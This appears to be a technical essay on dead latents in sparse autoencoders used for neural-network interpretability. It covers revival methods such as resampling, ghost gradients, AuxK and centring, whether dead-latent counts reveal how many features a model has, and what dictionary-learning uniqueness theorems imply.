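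This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations. However, the control matched the number of latents but not how much of the activation their subspace carries, so some of the difference could come from removing more signal. The result also concerns the subspace as a whole, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents might span the right subspace without pointing along the directions the model uses. They also acknowledge that they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

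We would learn much less about dead latents from the same design. Autoencoders can have thousands of them, which is often enough to span the whole activation space, so removing all their directions could leave nothing to train on. Researchers would have to choose a small group to remove.

Even then, a negative result would be hard to interpret. If a dead latent represented Latin verse and the training data contained no Latin, removing the latent's direction would take away only the small overlaps that other features have with it. The new autoencoder would probably have about as many dead latents as before, just as it would if the direction were random.

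A positive result could be misleading, because dead latents can differ from random directions before any training. Suppose the activations have 512 dimensions, vary equally in all of them, and have an outlier severity of γ = 3. By Simon and colleagues' formula, about 8% of ReLU latents start out dead, namely those that point most strongly away from the mean activation. If each latent's decoder direction starts as a copy of its encoder direction, the decoder directions of 100 dead latents span a subspace that contains about 47% of the mean's squared length, compared with about 20% for 100 random directions.

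Removing the dead latents' subspace would lower γ to about 2.4, so only about 4% of latents in a new autoencoder would start out dead. Removing 100 random directions as a control would leave γ near 3 and the dead share near 8%. The first removal would therefore produce half as many dead latents as the control, even though the weights of the original dead latents were random. Centring the activations before the experiment would avoid this misleading result.

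For dead latents, adding data would make more sense than removing directions. If a dead latent might represent Latin verse, researchers could train a second autoencoder on text that includes Latin and check whether it learns a live latent with a similar direction. The two directions would have to match more closely than random directions do, and the new latent would have to fire on Latin. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tried either kind of retraining on dead latents.

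## What does a dead latent represent once it is revived?

Researchers revive dead latents to avoid wasting capacity, and the revived latents are often useful, but they may not have been useful before. Some methods make a latent fire without changing its direction, while others replace its direction with one learned from the data. Revival is evidence about what the dead latent represented only if the direction stays the same.

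### Resampling overwrites the old weights

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by "resampling" them at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each time, they took six steps:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
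4. Draw one input for each dead latent, scale it to length 1, and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same input as the encoder direction, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set the bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

Resampling erases everything about the old latent except its position in the dictionary. Even a direction that perfectly represented Latin verse would be lost.

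The new weights don't represent a feature yet either, because a single activation is usually a sum of many features. With a bias of zero, the latent fires on every input that has a positive dot product with its encoder vector (after the autoencoder subtracts its shared bias), which can include many unrelated texts. It fires weakly because Bricken and colleagues made the encoder vector short to limit interference with the rest of the autoencoder. Training then continued for 900,000 more steps, or about 7.4 billion activations, which could turn the copied input into something more specific.

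Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the right hump of the firing-rate histogram, where almost all latents were interpretable. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights, so the choice of starting direction mattered. Bricken and colleagues suggest that resampling gives the autoencoder more chances to find promising directions. On that view, the dead latent's old direction was a failed attempt to find one. They describe their evidence for resampling and other training choices as anecdotal, without rigorous ablations.

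### Ghost gradients train dead latents on the error

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed "ghost gradients" as a replacement for resampling. This method adds a loss term that gradually changes a dead latent's weights instead of overwriting them. For this method, Anthropic counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing.

At each step, the autoencoder runs as usual and leaves an error x − x̂. It then runs again with only the dead latents and an exponential function in place of the ReLU. A latent with pre-activation z contributes exp(z) times its decoder direction. Because exp(z) is never zero, even a latent with a negative pre-activation receives a gradient. The method scales the combined output to half the length of the error and penalises the difference between the two. Because the scaled output is shorter than the error, the loss tends to fall when the dead latents' pre-activations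 rise.

Dead latents receive very unequal gradients. A latent with a pre-activation of −2 contributes exp(−2), or 0.14, while one at −10 contributes 0.00005, about 3,000 times less. The method scales only the sum of these contributions, so when some dead latents are near firing and others are far from it, the nearest receive most of the training.

Training after revival starts from the latent's old decoder direction, but the loss doesn't reward keeping it. The direction moves toward whatever the live latents currently fail to reconstruct. If the latent was dead from the start, its original direction was random, and anything useful in the revived latent comes from this later training.

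Anthropic initially reported very few dead latents, often none, and performance at least as good as with resampling for the same number of live latents. A month later, it disclosed a bug that had treated all latents as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit had come from applying the method to latents that weren't dead. The method helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones in early experiments.

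By April, Anthropic had stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients. Its new training setup started each encoder direction as a copy of the corresponding decoder direction and introduced the sparsity penalty gradually. With this setup, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and neither method lowered the loss any further. Even so, 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary that year were dead.

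### AuxK lets a latent learn while it is silent

AuxK is similar to ghost gradients but simpler. Gao and colleagues define the error of the ordinary reconstruction as e = x − x̂. They then take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use only these to build a second reconstruction ê, this time of the error. The extra loss is

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

and the total loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + α·L_aux, with α typically 1/32. The extra loss adds only about 10% to the computing cost, because the encoder has already calculated every pre-activation.

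In ablations by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and the reconstruction error was substantially worse. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, had 7% dead. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the ablations used 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and the largest autoencoder used GPT-4. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to AuxK combined with starting the encoder directions parallel to the decoder directions, rather than to AuxK alone.

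The low count of dead latents also partly reflects how AuxK works. AuxK trains latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, and the final count uses the same window. A latent that fires once every few million tokens therefore counts as live, and AuxK no longer trains it. Gao and colleagues didn't find a separate peak of rarely firing latents, but they measured firing rates on only 15 million tokens. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire once or twice in that sample, or not at all.

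Under AuxK, a dead latent's decoder direction does affect training, which is an exception to the argument that it has no effect. Suppose the live latents always leave an error of e = (0, 1) on Latin verse. A dead latent has the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and a pre-activation of 0.5 on these texts, too small to be among the k largest. It contributes (0.4, 0.3) to ê, which leaves e − ê = (−0.4, 0.7).

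Gradient descent moves the decoder direction by a multiple of 0.5 × (−0.4, 0.7). If one step moves it by (−0.04, 0.07), the new direction is (0.76, 0.67), and its similarity to the error rises from 0.60 to 0.66. The pre-activation also rises, because the decoder direction has a positive dot product with the remaining error.

Repeating this brings the decoder direction to (0, 1) and the pre-activation to 1. But if k live latents all have values above 1 on every Latin text, the latent never fires, so it is dead by the usual definition even though it has learned exactly the direction that the live latents miss.

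A dead latent trained with AuxK can contain real information, but it may not represent a feature of the model. The reconstruction error can also include noise, mixtures of several features, or features that live latents already represent. If a text contains 40 features, each with its own live latent, and k is 32, the reconstruction leaves out 8 of them. AuxK may then train a dead latent to represent one of those 8, duplicating the live latent that already does.

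The exception also doesn't cover all dead latents. Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK applies a ReLU before it builds the second reconstruction, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing and receives no gradient. A latent with a positive pre-activation receives a gradient only if its pre-activation is among the 512 largest of the dead latents. With 7% of 16 million latents dead, at most 512 of about 1.1 million dead latents receive a gradient on each input.

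*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces AuxK's ReLU with a leaky version, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through. In an artificial test, latents with negative pre-activations received a gradient from the leaky version but not from the standard one.

However, the artificial test shows only that the gradient exists, and a non-zero gradient may not help revive the latent. Suppose the leaky function turns a pre-activation of −2 into −0.02. The latent then contributes −0.02 times its decoder direction, which reduces the loss if that direction points away from the error. In that case, lowering the pre-activation reduces the loss further, so training moves the latent away from firing. If the decoder direction points along the error, training pushes the latent toward firing instead.

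### Making a latent fire without changing its decoder direction

A method that left the decoder direction alone would come closer to uncovering what a dead latent contains. In January 2025, Anthropic described a small penalty on latents that don't fire, called the pre-act loss, and reported that it was extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. The published formula uses the latent's output, but the name suggests that the penalty applies to its pre-activation z. For a threshold θ and a decoder direction d, the penalty on a silent latent would then be proportional to

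(θ − z)·‖d‖

The gradient of this penalty changes the length of d but not its direction, apart from any rotation that Adam causes. On every input x where the latent is inactive, it also raises the bias and adds a multiple of x to the encoder direction, so the encoder moves roughly toward the average activation. The penalty doesn't depend on the reconstruction error, so it contains no information about which features are missing.

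When the latent first fires again, its decoder direction is therefore about the same as when it was dead. If it represented Latin verse before it died, its decoder still has roughly that direction. But the altered encoder may make it fire on something else, and the reconstruction loss will then train the decoder to match the new inputs.

The two natural ways of recovering described earlier, weaker live latents and a shift in the shared bias, also don't change a dead latent's own weights. If the latent was dead from the start, its direction is still random when it first fires, and useful training begins after that.

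Anthropic also set the starting biases so that each latent initially fires on 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, that is about 1% of inputs. This method prevents latents from dying rather than reviving dead ones, so it can't show what a revived latent represents.

### Centring the activations

Mean-centring also works before training. Simon and colleagues set the autoencoder's shared bias to the centre of the activations, which cancels the constant shift described earlier. For the centre, they usually use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. In the protein model ESM3, this reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to near zero, without AuxK.

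To find out whether the resulting dictionaries were better, they returned to their synthetic data with 100 known feature directions, this time with an outlier severity of γ = 40. For each true direction, they found the most similar decoder direction, then averaged the similarities. The average was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

The uncentred dictionary, which had the lower score, matched the true features barely better than random vectors would. The best match among 100 random directions in 50 dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.35.

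This is also the most direct evidence about whether the dead latents had already encoded the missing features. The score depends only on the latents' directions, so a dead latent pointing along a true feature would have raised it if the score included the whole dictionary, as its definition implies. The uncentred dictionary still had many dead latents after 2 million steps, and its score was nearly at chance, so those latents can't have contained good matches for many of the missing features. However, the data are artificial, and most of these latents had probably never learned anything. Latents that die after a long active period could be different.

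For ESM3, Simon and colleagues used biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They selected 187 of 833 concepts that an earlier analysis of a related model, ESM2, had detected at least moderately well. For each latent and concept, they trained a simple classifier to predict the concept from the latent's activation on 10,000 protein sequences. They counted a concept as found if the classifier for at least one latent had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is high only if most of a classifier's positive predictions are right and it finds most of the true cases.

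| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents found 100 concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large found only 73. In the main experiment on this layer, about 75% of latents were dead without centring. If the same share was dead here, the larger dictionary had about 2,048 live latents, as many as the small centred one, and still found fewer concepts. Centring may therefore improve the latents that would have been live without it, as well as adding more live ones. But these dictionaries allowed only 16 active latents per input, so more than 75% of the larger one may have been dead.

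The number of dead latents isn't enough to judge a remedy. On the same ESM3 layer, LayerNorm, a common way to rescale activations, reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the autoencoder found fewer concepts than the uncorrected one, in which about 75% of latents were dead.

These results are evidence that the unused places in the dictionary were usable and that the original dictionaries were missing features. They don't support the stronger claim that dead latents had encoded those features. A latent that would have been dead without centring starts with the same random decoder direction with or without it, but centring lets the latent fire and learn from the data.

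### Whitening changes what the latents have to explain

Centring isn't enough for Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 principal components account for nearly all the variance. For such cases, Simon and colleagues recommend PCA whitening, which makes the activations vary equally along every component. Whitening eliminated the remaining dead latents at initialization in every affected layer, including those in other models.

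Unlike centring, whitening changes how much each direction matters to the loss. Evo1's other 4,092 components account for 1% of the variance before whitening and 99.9% after it, so the loss then depends mostly on reconstructing variation that previously had little effect on it. The newly live latents may represent rare but meaningful features in those directions, or noise.

Simon and colleagues cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening improved latents on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the latents that whitening revives in Evo1 are meaningful.

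### Are revived latents as interpretable as others?

Simon and colleagues also scored each latent's coherence, using a separate model to measure the similarity in meaning between the inputs that activated it most strongly. In ESM3, about twice as many latents scored above 0.5 with centring as without it, for dictionaries of the same size. In the vision model DINOv3, almost no latents had meaningful scores without centring, but most had non-zero scores with it.

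Centring doubled the number of coherent latents, but the average live latent may have become less coherent. If centring cut the dead share from 75% to near zero in this comparison too, it roughly quadrupled the number of live latents, and the fraction of them scoring above 0.5 would have fallen by about half. The autoencoder would still be more useful overall, but the added latents would be less coherent on average than the original ones.

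Other recent results mostly concern how many latents are dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders for medical search on text embeddings from a Gemini model, using an AuxK-style loss. With 64 active latents, the average number of dead latents across three runs fell from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. The 95% margin on the lower figure was ±116, so the runs differed a lot. The paper leaves for future work the trade-off between keeping latents alive and retrieving the right documents.

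*SynthSAEBench* finds that adapting AuxK to the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders reduced dead latents and improved quality, especially when few latents fired per input. But the better scores are for the whole autoencoder, so they could come from the revived latents or from latents that were already live and no longer have to compensate for dead ones.

Anthropic's January 2025 notes report no test of whether revived latents are interpretable. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) measured interpretability to compare three designs that compute pre-activations differently, but it did not compare revived latents with others. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, then predicted which new tokens would activate it. A latent passed if the predictions were at least 50% accurate. Between 19% and 21% of the 1,000 latents tested in each design passed.

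Researchers could run the same test on revived latents by saving copies of the autoencoder during training, recording which latents died and later revived, and comparing the revived latents' pass rate with that of latents that never died. With 1,000 latents in each group and a pass rate of about 20%, they could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points or more. They would need to match the groups for firing rate, because revived latents may fire less often, which could affect how easy they are to describe.

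To find out whether revival had uncovered anything, researchers could also compare each latent's decoder direction just before it revived with its direction at the end of training. A high similarity would suggest that the dead latent already had its final direction, unless the direction had stayed close to its random starting value. For latents that were dead from the start, a cleaner experiment would be to train two autoencoders from the same random weights, one with centring and one without. Researchers could then take each latent that stayed dead without centring and check what the corresponding latent learned in the other autoencoder.

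## Does the number of dead latents tell us how many features a model has?

Researchers use revival methods because they see dead latents as wasted capacity. But a latent might also die because the dictionary has more entries than the model has features. If so, researchers could estimate the number of features by enlarging the dictionary until latents start to die.

Suppose a model has exactly 1,000 features, each a single direction. In a dictionary of 800 latents, some features always lack a latent, so giving one of them to an idle latent would lower the loss, and no latent should stay dead. In a dictionary of 1,500, the first 1,000 latents can represent everything. The other 500 have nothing left to reconstruct, so the sparsity penalty should silence them. With M features and N latents, the argument predicts:

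dead latents = max(0, N − M)

live latents = min(N, M)

Latents should start dying when the number of latents, N, exceeds the number of features, M. The number of live latents should then stay at M however large the dictionary gets. This assumes that every latent gets used in training while there are still features left to represent, and that every extra latent dies.

### A test on data with a known answer

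Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture proposed this test in 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known feature directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. Each sample contained only a few features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

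They then trained ReLU autoencoders with many combinations of dictionary size and L1 penalty. Latents almost never died when the dictionary had no more latents than there were true features, but they began to die in larger dictionaries. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as true features still recovered the features almost completely.

However, latents also died when the penalty was too strong, so the dictionary size at which deaths began depended on the penalty. Conjecture therefore looked for the largest dictionary and strongest penalty that together left no latents dead. This combination fell within the range where the autoencoders recovered the true features best.

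The method didn't work on a small language model with six layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, because no latents died even in the largest dictionaries. If the argument holds, the model has more features than the largest dictionary had latents. Conjecture estimated over 100,000 features, or about 390 per dimension, but called the evidence very weak and tentative.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes also gave a different result from the toy data. Their directions should have matched closely if they had all found the model's features, but the directions were often quite different. The absence of dead latents therefore didn't mean that the autoencoders had all learned the same features.

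In a later retrospective, one of the authors regretted giving a specific number, because many people seemed to have read too much into it despite the caveats. The author also strongly suspected that the language-model autoencoders were undertrained. Latents can take a long time to die, so if training was too short, some surplus latents may not have died yet.

The author also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents. In a dictionary 100 times larger, the penalty on the same latent value is 100 times smaller. The retrospective says only that this made good settings harder to find, but it would also have helped latents survive in the largest dictionaries, where they are expected to die in this test.

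In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, repeated the experiments with a much smaller language model, whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. They made the toy data harder, with 512 features in 64 dimensions. The toy and language-model results looked more alike than before. They very tentatively estimated that a 64-neuron layer of the language model had between 512 and 1,024 features.

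Their slides describe a sample of 31 latents from this layer, with six marked as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things, and one as possibly dead. Even in this tiny model, the number of live latents wasn't simply the number of features.

### Dead latents and missing concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet are a much larger test. Multiplying their sizes by the reported shares of dead latents gives approximate counts:

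| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 0.02 million | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

The live count rose from about 1.0 million in the smallest dictionary to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million in the larger ones, so running out of features can't explain why latents died in the smallest. In both steps, the live count grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the dictionary size, with no sign of levelling off, although three dictionaries are too few to establish a trend.

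Templeton and colleagues also checked whether known concepts had latents of their own. They gave the model a prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any description specifically named the concept or some part of it.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, where nearly 22 million latents, more than half the total, were dead. If the model has a feature for each borough, then latents can die even when the dictionary is still missing some of the model's features.

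A model can represent a borough without having a separate direction for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Their search could also have missed a borough's latent that was only the sixth strongest. They still took the result as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

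"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked which concepts had a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't.

A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

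The number of live latents therefore seems to track how far an autoencoder has gotten down a list of concepts ordered from most to least frequent. It would equal the model's number of features only if the list ended there. If this pattern holds, an autoencoder would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The sample used to count dead latents also introduces error. A latent that fires on average once in 11.7 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so some latents counted as dead may represent concepts close to the rarest that the largest dictionary learned.

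### Deaths with four features for every latent

Nobody knows how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but *SynthSAEBench* provides 16,384 artificial features and recommends training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents on them. Each latent could have its own feature, with 12,288 features left over, so under the surplus argument, no latents should be dead.

Yet two of the five designs the paper tests had a problem with dead latents. One was BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each input. The other, its Matryoshka version, was affected more. Deaths rose at 15 active latents per input, fewer than half the 34 features present on average in the data, and the paper attributes this to poor solutions reached in training.

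Other designs trained on the same data did not have this problem. Standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty worked without an extra loss for dead latents, as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which repeatedly choose the latent that best fits the part of the input still unexplained, never had dead latents.

The matching pursuit dictionaries had no dead latents and the best reconstructions of the five designs, but they were poor at recovering the true features. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to overfitting, because the more flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between feature directions to reduce reconstruction error.

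So the number of dead latents can change with the training method while the number of features stays the same. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* showed in synthetic experiments that this number can also change with the constant offset in the activations.

### Duplicates that stay alive

The number of live latents might not be a lower bound on the number of features, because several live latents can represent the same feature, and an L1 penalty doesn't always prevent this. If each of the 11.7 million live latents represents a different feature, Claude 3 Sonnet has at least 11.7 million features.

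Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction, of length 1, and a feature is present along it at strength 1. If the latents have values f₁ and f₂, the loss is

(1 − f₁ − f₂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂)

The loss depends only on the sum of the two values. With λ = 0.4, it is lowest when the sum is 0.8, whether one latent supplies all of it or each supplies 0.4. An exact copy can therefore stay alive without increasing the loss. A slightly less accurate copy does increase it, which is why Conjecture expected only the most accurate copy to survive. A penalty on the number of active latents would also favour a single latent, since the penalty for two would be twice as large.

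Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for near-copies by comparing each decoder direction with its closest neighbour in the same dictionary. They trained an autoencoder with 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty on the image classifier Inception-v1. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a very similar neighbour, and the paper suggests these could be duplicates.

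Near-copies were much rarer in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary of about 262,000 latents and found that every neighbour was dead over more than 250 million tokens.

These neighbours fit the surplus argument, because each died while a nearly identical latent stayed alive. They also show that a dead latent's direction isn't always random. Many of the live partners fire on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether several latents once shared a more complex feature and became so similar that training eliminated one, reducing the number active. At most about 100 latents were involved, so this explains very few of the deaths in a dictionary of that size.

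### One concept, eleven latents

Live latents can also divide a concept into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two related ones in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. The eleven had similar directions but responded to more specific subjects.

If every live latent in the smallest dictionary had split into eleven, the largest would have had about 11.3 million live latents, close to the actual 11.7 million. Splitting alone could therefore explain almost all of the growth. It didn't produce every new latent, because the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. But the same live count could come from many new concepts or from finer divisions of old ones.

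It is also unclear which number is correct. The model might have one San Francisco feature that the autoencoder splits, or eleven features that the small dictionary merged. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls this ambiguity fundamental and notes that it leaves researchers unsure whether they are discovering features or creating them.

### Features that can absorb any number of latents

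Splitting could go on almost without limit if a feature isn't a single direction. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle. Researchers call a curve like this, or a surface in more dimensions, a feature manifold.

Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1. A point halfway between two neighboring latents needs a value of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would need only 1. Adding latents therefore lowers the L1 penalty. Averaged over the circle, the total needed for exact reconstruction is 1.27 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with 8, and 1.006 with 24.

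Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained autoencoders on a circle. The loss kept falling until the autoencoders had dozens of latents. On spheres with more dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. All these latents can be live, even though the data contain only one feature.

In a real model, those latents could have represented other features instead. To study this trade-off, Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means features become rare more quickly. They also assume that n latents on a manifold leave a loss proportional to n^−β, so a small β means the loss falls slowly but keeps falling as latents are added.

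Suppose the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature needs just one latent. If training distributes the latents in the best possible way, the outcome follows from comparing two uses for an additional latent:

1. Adding it to the n latents already on the manifold reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β).
2. Giving it to the i-th feature, which has no latent yet, reduces the loss by i^−(1+α).
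3. The two reductions are equal when i = (n^(1+β)/β)^(1/(1+α)). More common features than this get a latent, and rarer ones don't.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this gives i ≈ 7.4·n^0.7. In a dictionary of 100 million latents, about 97 million represent the manifold, which leaves about 2.9 million for all other features. In a simulation of this kind by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The other latents could all be live, in which case the live count would be more than 30 times too high.

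Real autoencoders may not behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as it would if a feature could vary in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. A circle then needs about four latents, one for each direction along two axes. They consider varying distances more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

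Nobody knows the true value of α either. If each latent represents one feature, the latents' firing rates should follow the same curve as the features' frequencies. The measured slopes for two Gemma Scope dictionaries were −0.74 and −0.57, from which the paper infers an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α) has a slope of −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative. By the paper's analysis, the number of features discovered would then grow in proportion to the autoencoder's size. But splitting and manifolds also change how often latents fire, so the slopes are weak evidence about α.

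### What the counts can indicate

The number of dead latents measures how much of a dictionary is in use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) interprets the drop from 90% to 7% dead latents with AuxK and matched starting weights as an increase in how much of the dictionary is used. Determining whether the live latents correspond to the model's features requires a separate evaluation. The paper also distinguishes the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose, from the number of features, which they don't know.

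Knowing how much of the dictionary is in use helps when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, enlarging the dictionary did not measurably change the sparsest autoencoders' error on new data. There may have been nothing more to learn, or, as the paper points out, these autoencoders may have been unable to revive their dead latents, in which case the larger dictionaries never made full use of their extra entries.

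Researchers can also compare models if they train all the autoencoders the same way. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses autoencoders to measure how many features a network effectively represents. It recommends using the result to compare complexity rather than as a literal count of features. Different starting weights or training procedures could produce different numbers for the same network.

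DuPlessie (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, which compares dead latents across 24 deep Q-networks. The paper suggests that the autoencoders may in some sense capture the "true" number of features needed for a task. A deep Q-network learns by trial and error to predict how much reward each possible action will bring. These networks learned to play the video game Ms. Pacman, and their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points.

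For each network, DuPlessie trained a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Between 70% and 85% of the latents never fired over 2,500 games, leaving roughly 300 to 600 live ones. The networks that played best tended to have a moderate number of live latents, while networks with very few or very many tended to score worse. A quadratic function of the number of live latents explained 33% of the variation in scores (p = 0.015).

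This is some evidence that the live count is related to how well a network plays, but the live count leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the sample is only 24 networks. Something other than the number of features could also explain the relationship. Weak networks may play shorter games and reach fewer situations, so 2,500 of their games would give latents fewer chances to fire. The networks may also differ in how far their average activation is from zero, and an average far from zero can kill latents regardless of the number of features.

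One latent in the study is evidence that the live count is not the true number of features. It fires in two different situations. In one, it encourages the network to move up and to the right, toward a power-up. In the other, it encourages moving right and discourages moving left, which may help the player catch a ghost. DuPlessie observes that a shortage of latents can't explain why one latent covers both situations, because the autoencoder had very many dead ones. If the live count were the true number of features, each situation should have had its own latent.

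DuPlessie describes one autoencoder per network, so it is unclear how much the live count would vary if training were repeated. Training several autoencoders on each network with different seeds would answer this. If the counts varied as much between seeds as between networks, we could learn little about the networks from them.

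## Do dead latents count against the claim that sparse autoencoders find a true basis?

The strong form of the claim is that a model builds its activations from one particular set of features, and that a good enough autoencoder finds each of them. Researchers in signal processing studied a similar question long before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. They asked when sparse data determine the dictionary that generated them. Their theorems help us work out what dead latents are evidence of.

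### What a uniqueness theorem guarantees

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data that really are sparse sums. A hidden dictionary A has m entries, and each sample mixes at most k of them. Someone who sees only the samples fits another dictionary B, also with m entries, and reproduces every sample exactly with at most k entries of B. Then B must be the same as A, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if two conditions hold:

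1. No two different mixtures of at most k entries of A give the same sample.
2. The samples include enough varied mixtures of every possible choice of k entries. If the mixing values are random, k + 1 samples for each choice are enough.

The case k = 1 shows how the proof works. Each sample is then a multiple of one entry of A and must also be a multiple of one entry of B. So each entry of A is parallel to some entry of B. Two entries of A can't be parallel to the same entry of B, because they would then be parallel to each other, which condition 1 rules out. Since A and B each have m entries, every entry of B is matched to exactly one entry of A.

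As in the theorem by Peng and colleagues, an extra entry in B that no sample uses can point in any direction, because no step of the proof depends on it.

Condition 2 is hard to meet for a large dictionary. With 10 entries and k = 2, there are 45 pairs, and 135 random samples are enough. With 16,384 entries and k = 64, a common size for a sparse autoencoder, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets of 64 entries, and no training run could cover them all. Covering them is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which much less data seemed to be enough. They also leave open whether training will converge on a solution.

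In practice, activations are noisy and nobody knows m. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, therefore allow a small error ε in every sample and a learned dictionary with more than m entries. If ε is small enough, they prove that the learned dictionary has at least m entries, and that at least

m − (r − 1)(m̄ − m)

of the true ones are among them, up to an error proportional to ε. Here m̄ is the size of the learned dictionary. The data must contain certain groups of k entries that occur together, and r is the number of groups to which each entry belongs. For example, one can arrange 1,024 entries in a 32 × 32 grid and use its rows and columns as the groups, which gives k = 32 and r = 2. A learned dictionary of 1,100 entries then contains at least 948 of the 1,024 true ones.

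In this example, each surplus entry lowers the number of guaranteed true entries by one, but only if the surplus entry is live. Suppose 76 of the 1,100 entries are dead. Deleting them changes no reconstruction, so the theorem applies to the remaining 1,024 entries and guarantees all of the true ones. The same deletion shows that any dictionary that fits the data closely enough must have at least m live entries.

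### "Dead latents are false features, so the basis is false"

Many dead latents have random decoder directions, and random directions aren't features, so the strong claim is false if it means that every decoder direction is a feature. But nobody needs to defend that version, because deleting the dead latents leaves the reconstructions exactly the same.

Dead latents can even be part of an ideal solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) construct a solution for a dictionary with more latents than the model has features. Each feature gets its own latent, and the remaining latents are dead, with all their weights at zero. The loss is close to zero if the features' directions overlap little.

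The argument is stronger for text outside the sample. If a latent with a random direction starts to fire on chat conversations, it adds that direction to the reconstructions and becomes a false feature in the ordinary sense. But the latent would then be live, so the objection would no longer be about a dead latent.

### "Dead latents are harmless padding"

By the lower limit above, a defender of the strong claim can dismiss dead latents as surplus entries in an oversized dictionary only if the live latents already fit the data and there are at least m of them. If features are missing while some latents are dead, the dictionary isn't a solution to which the theorem applies.

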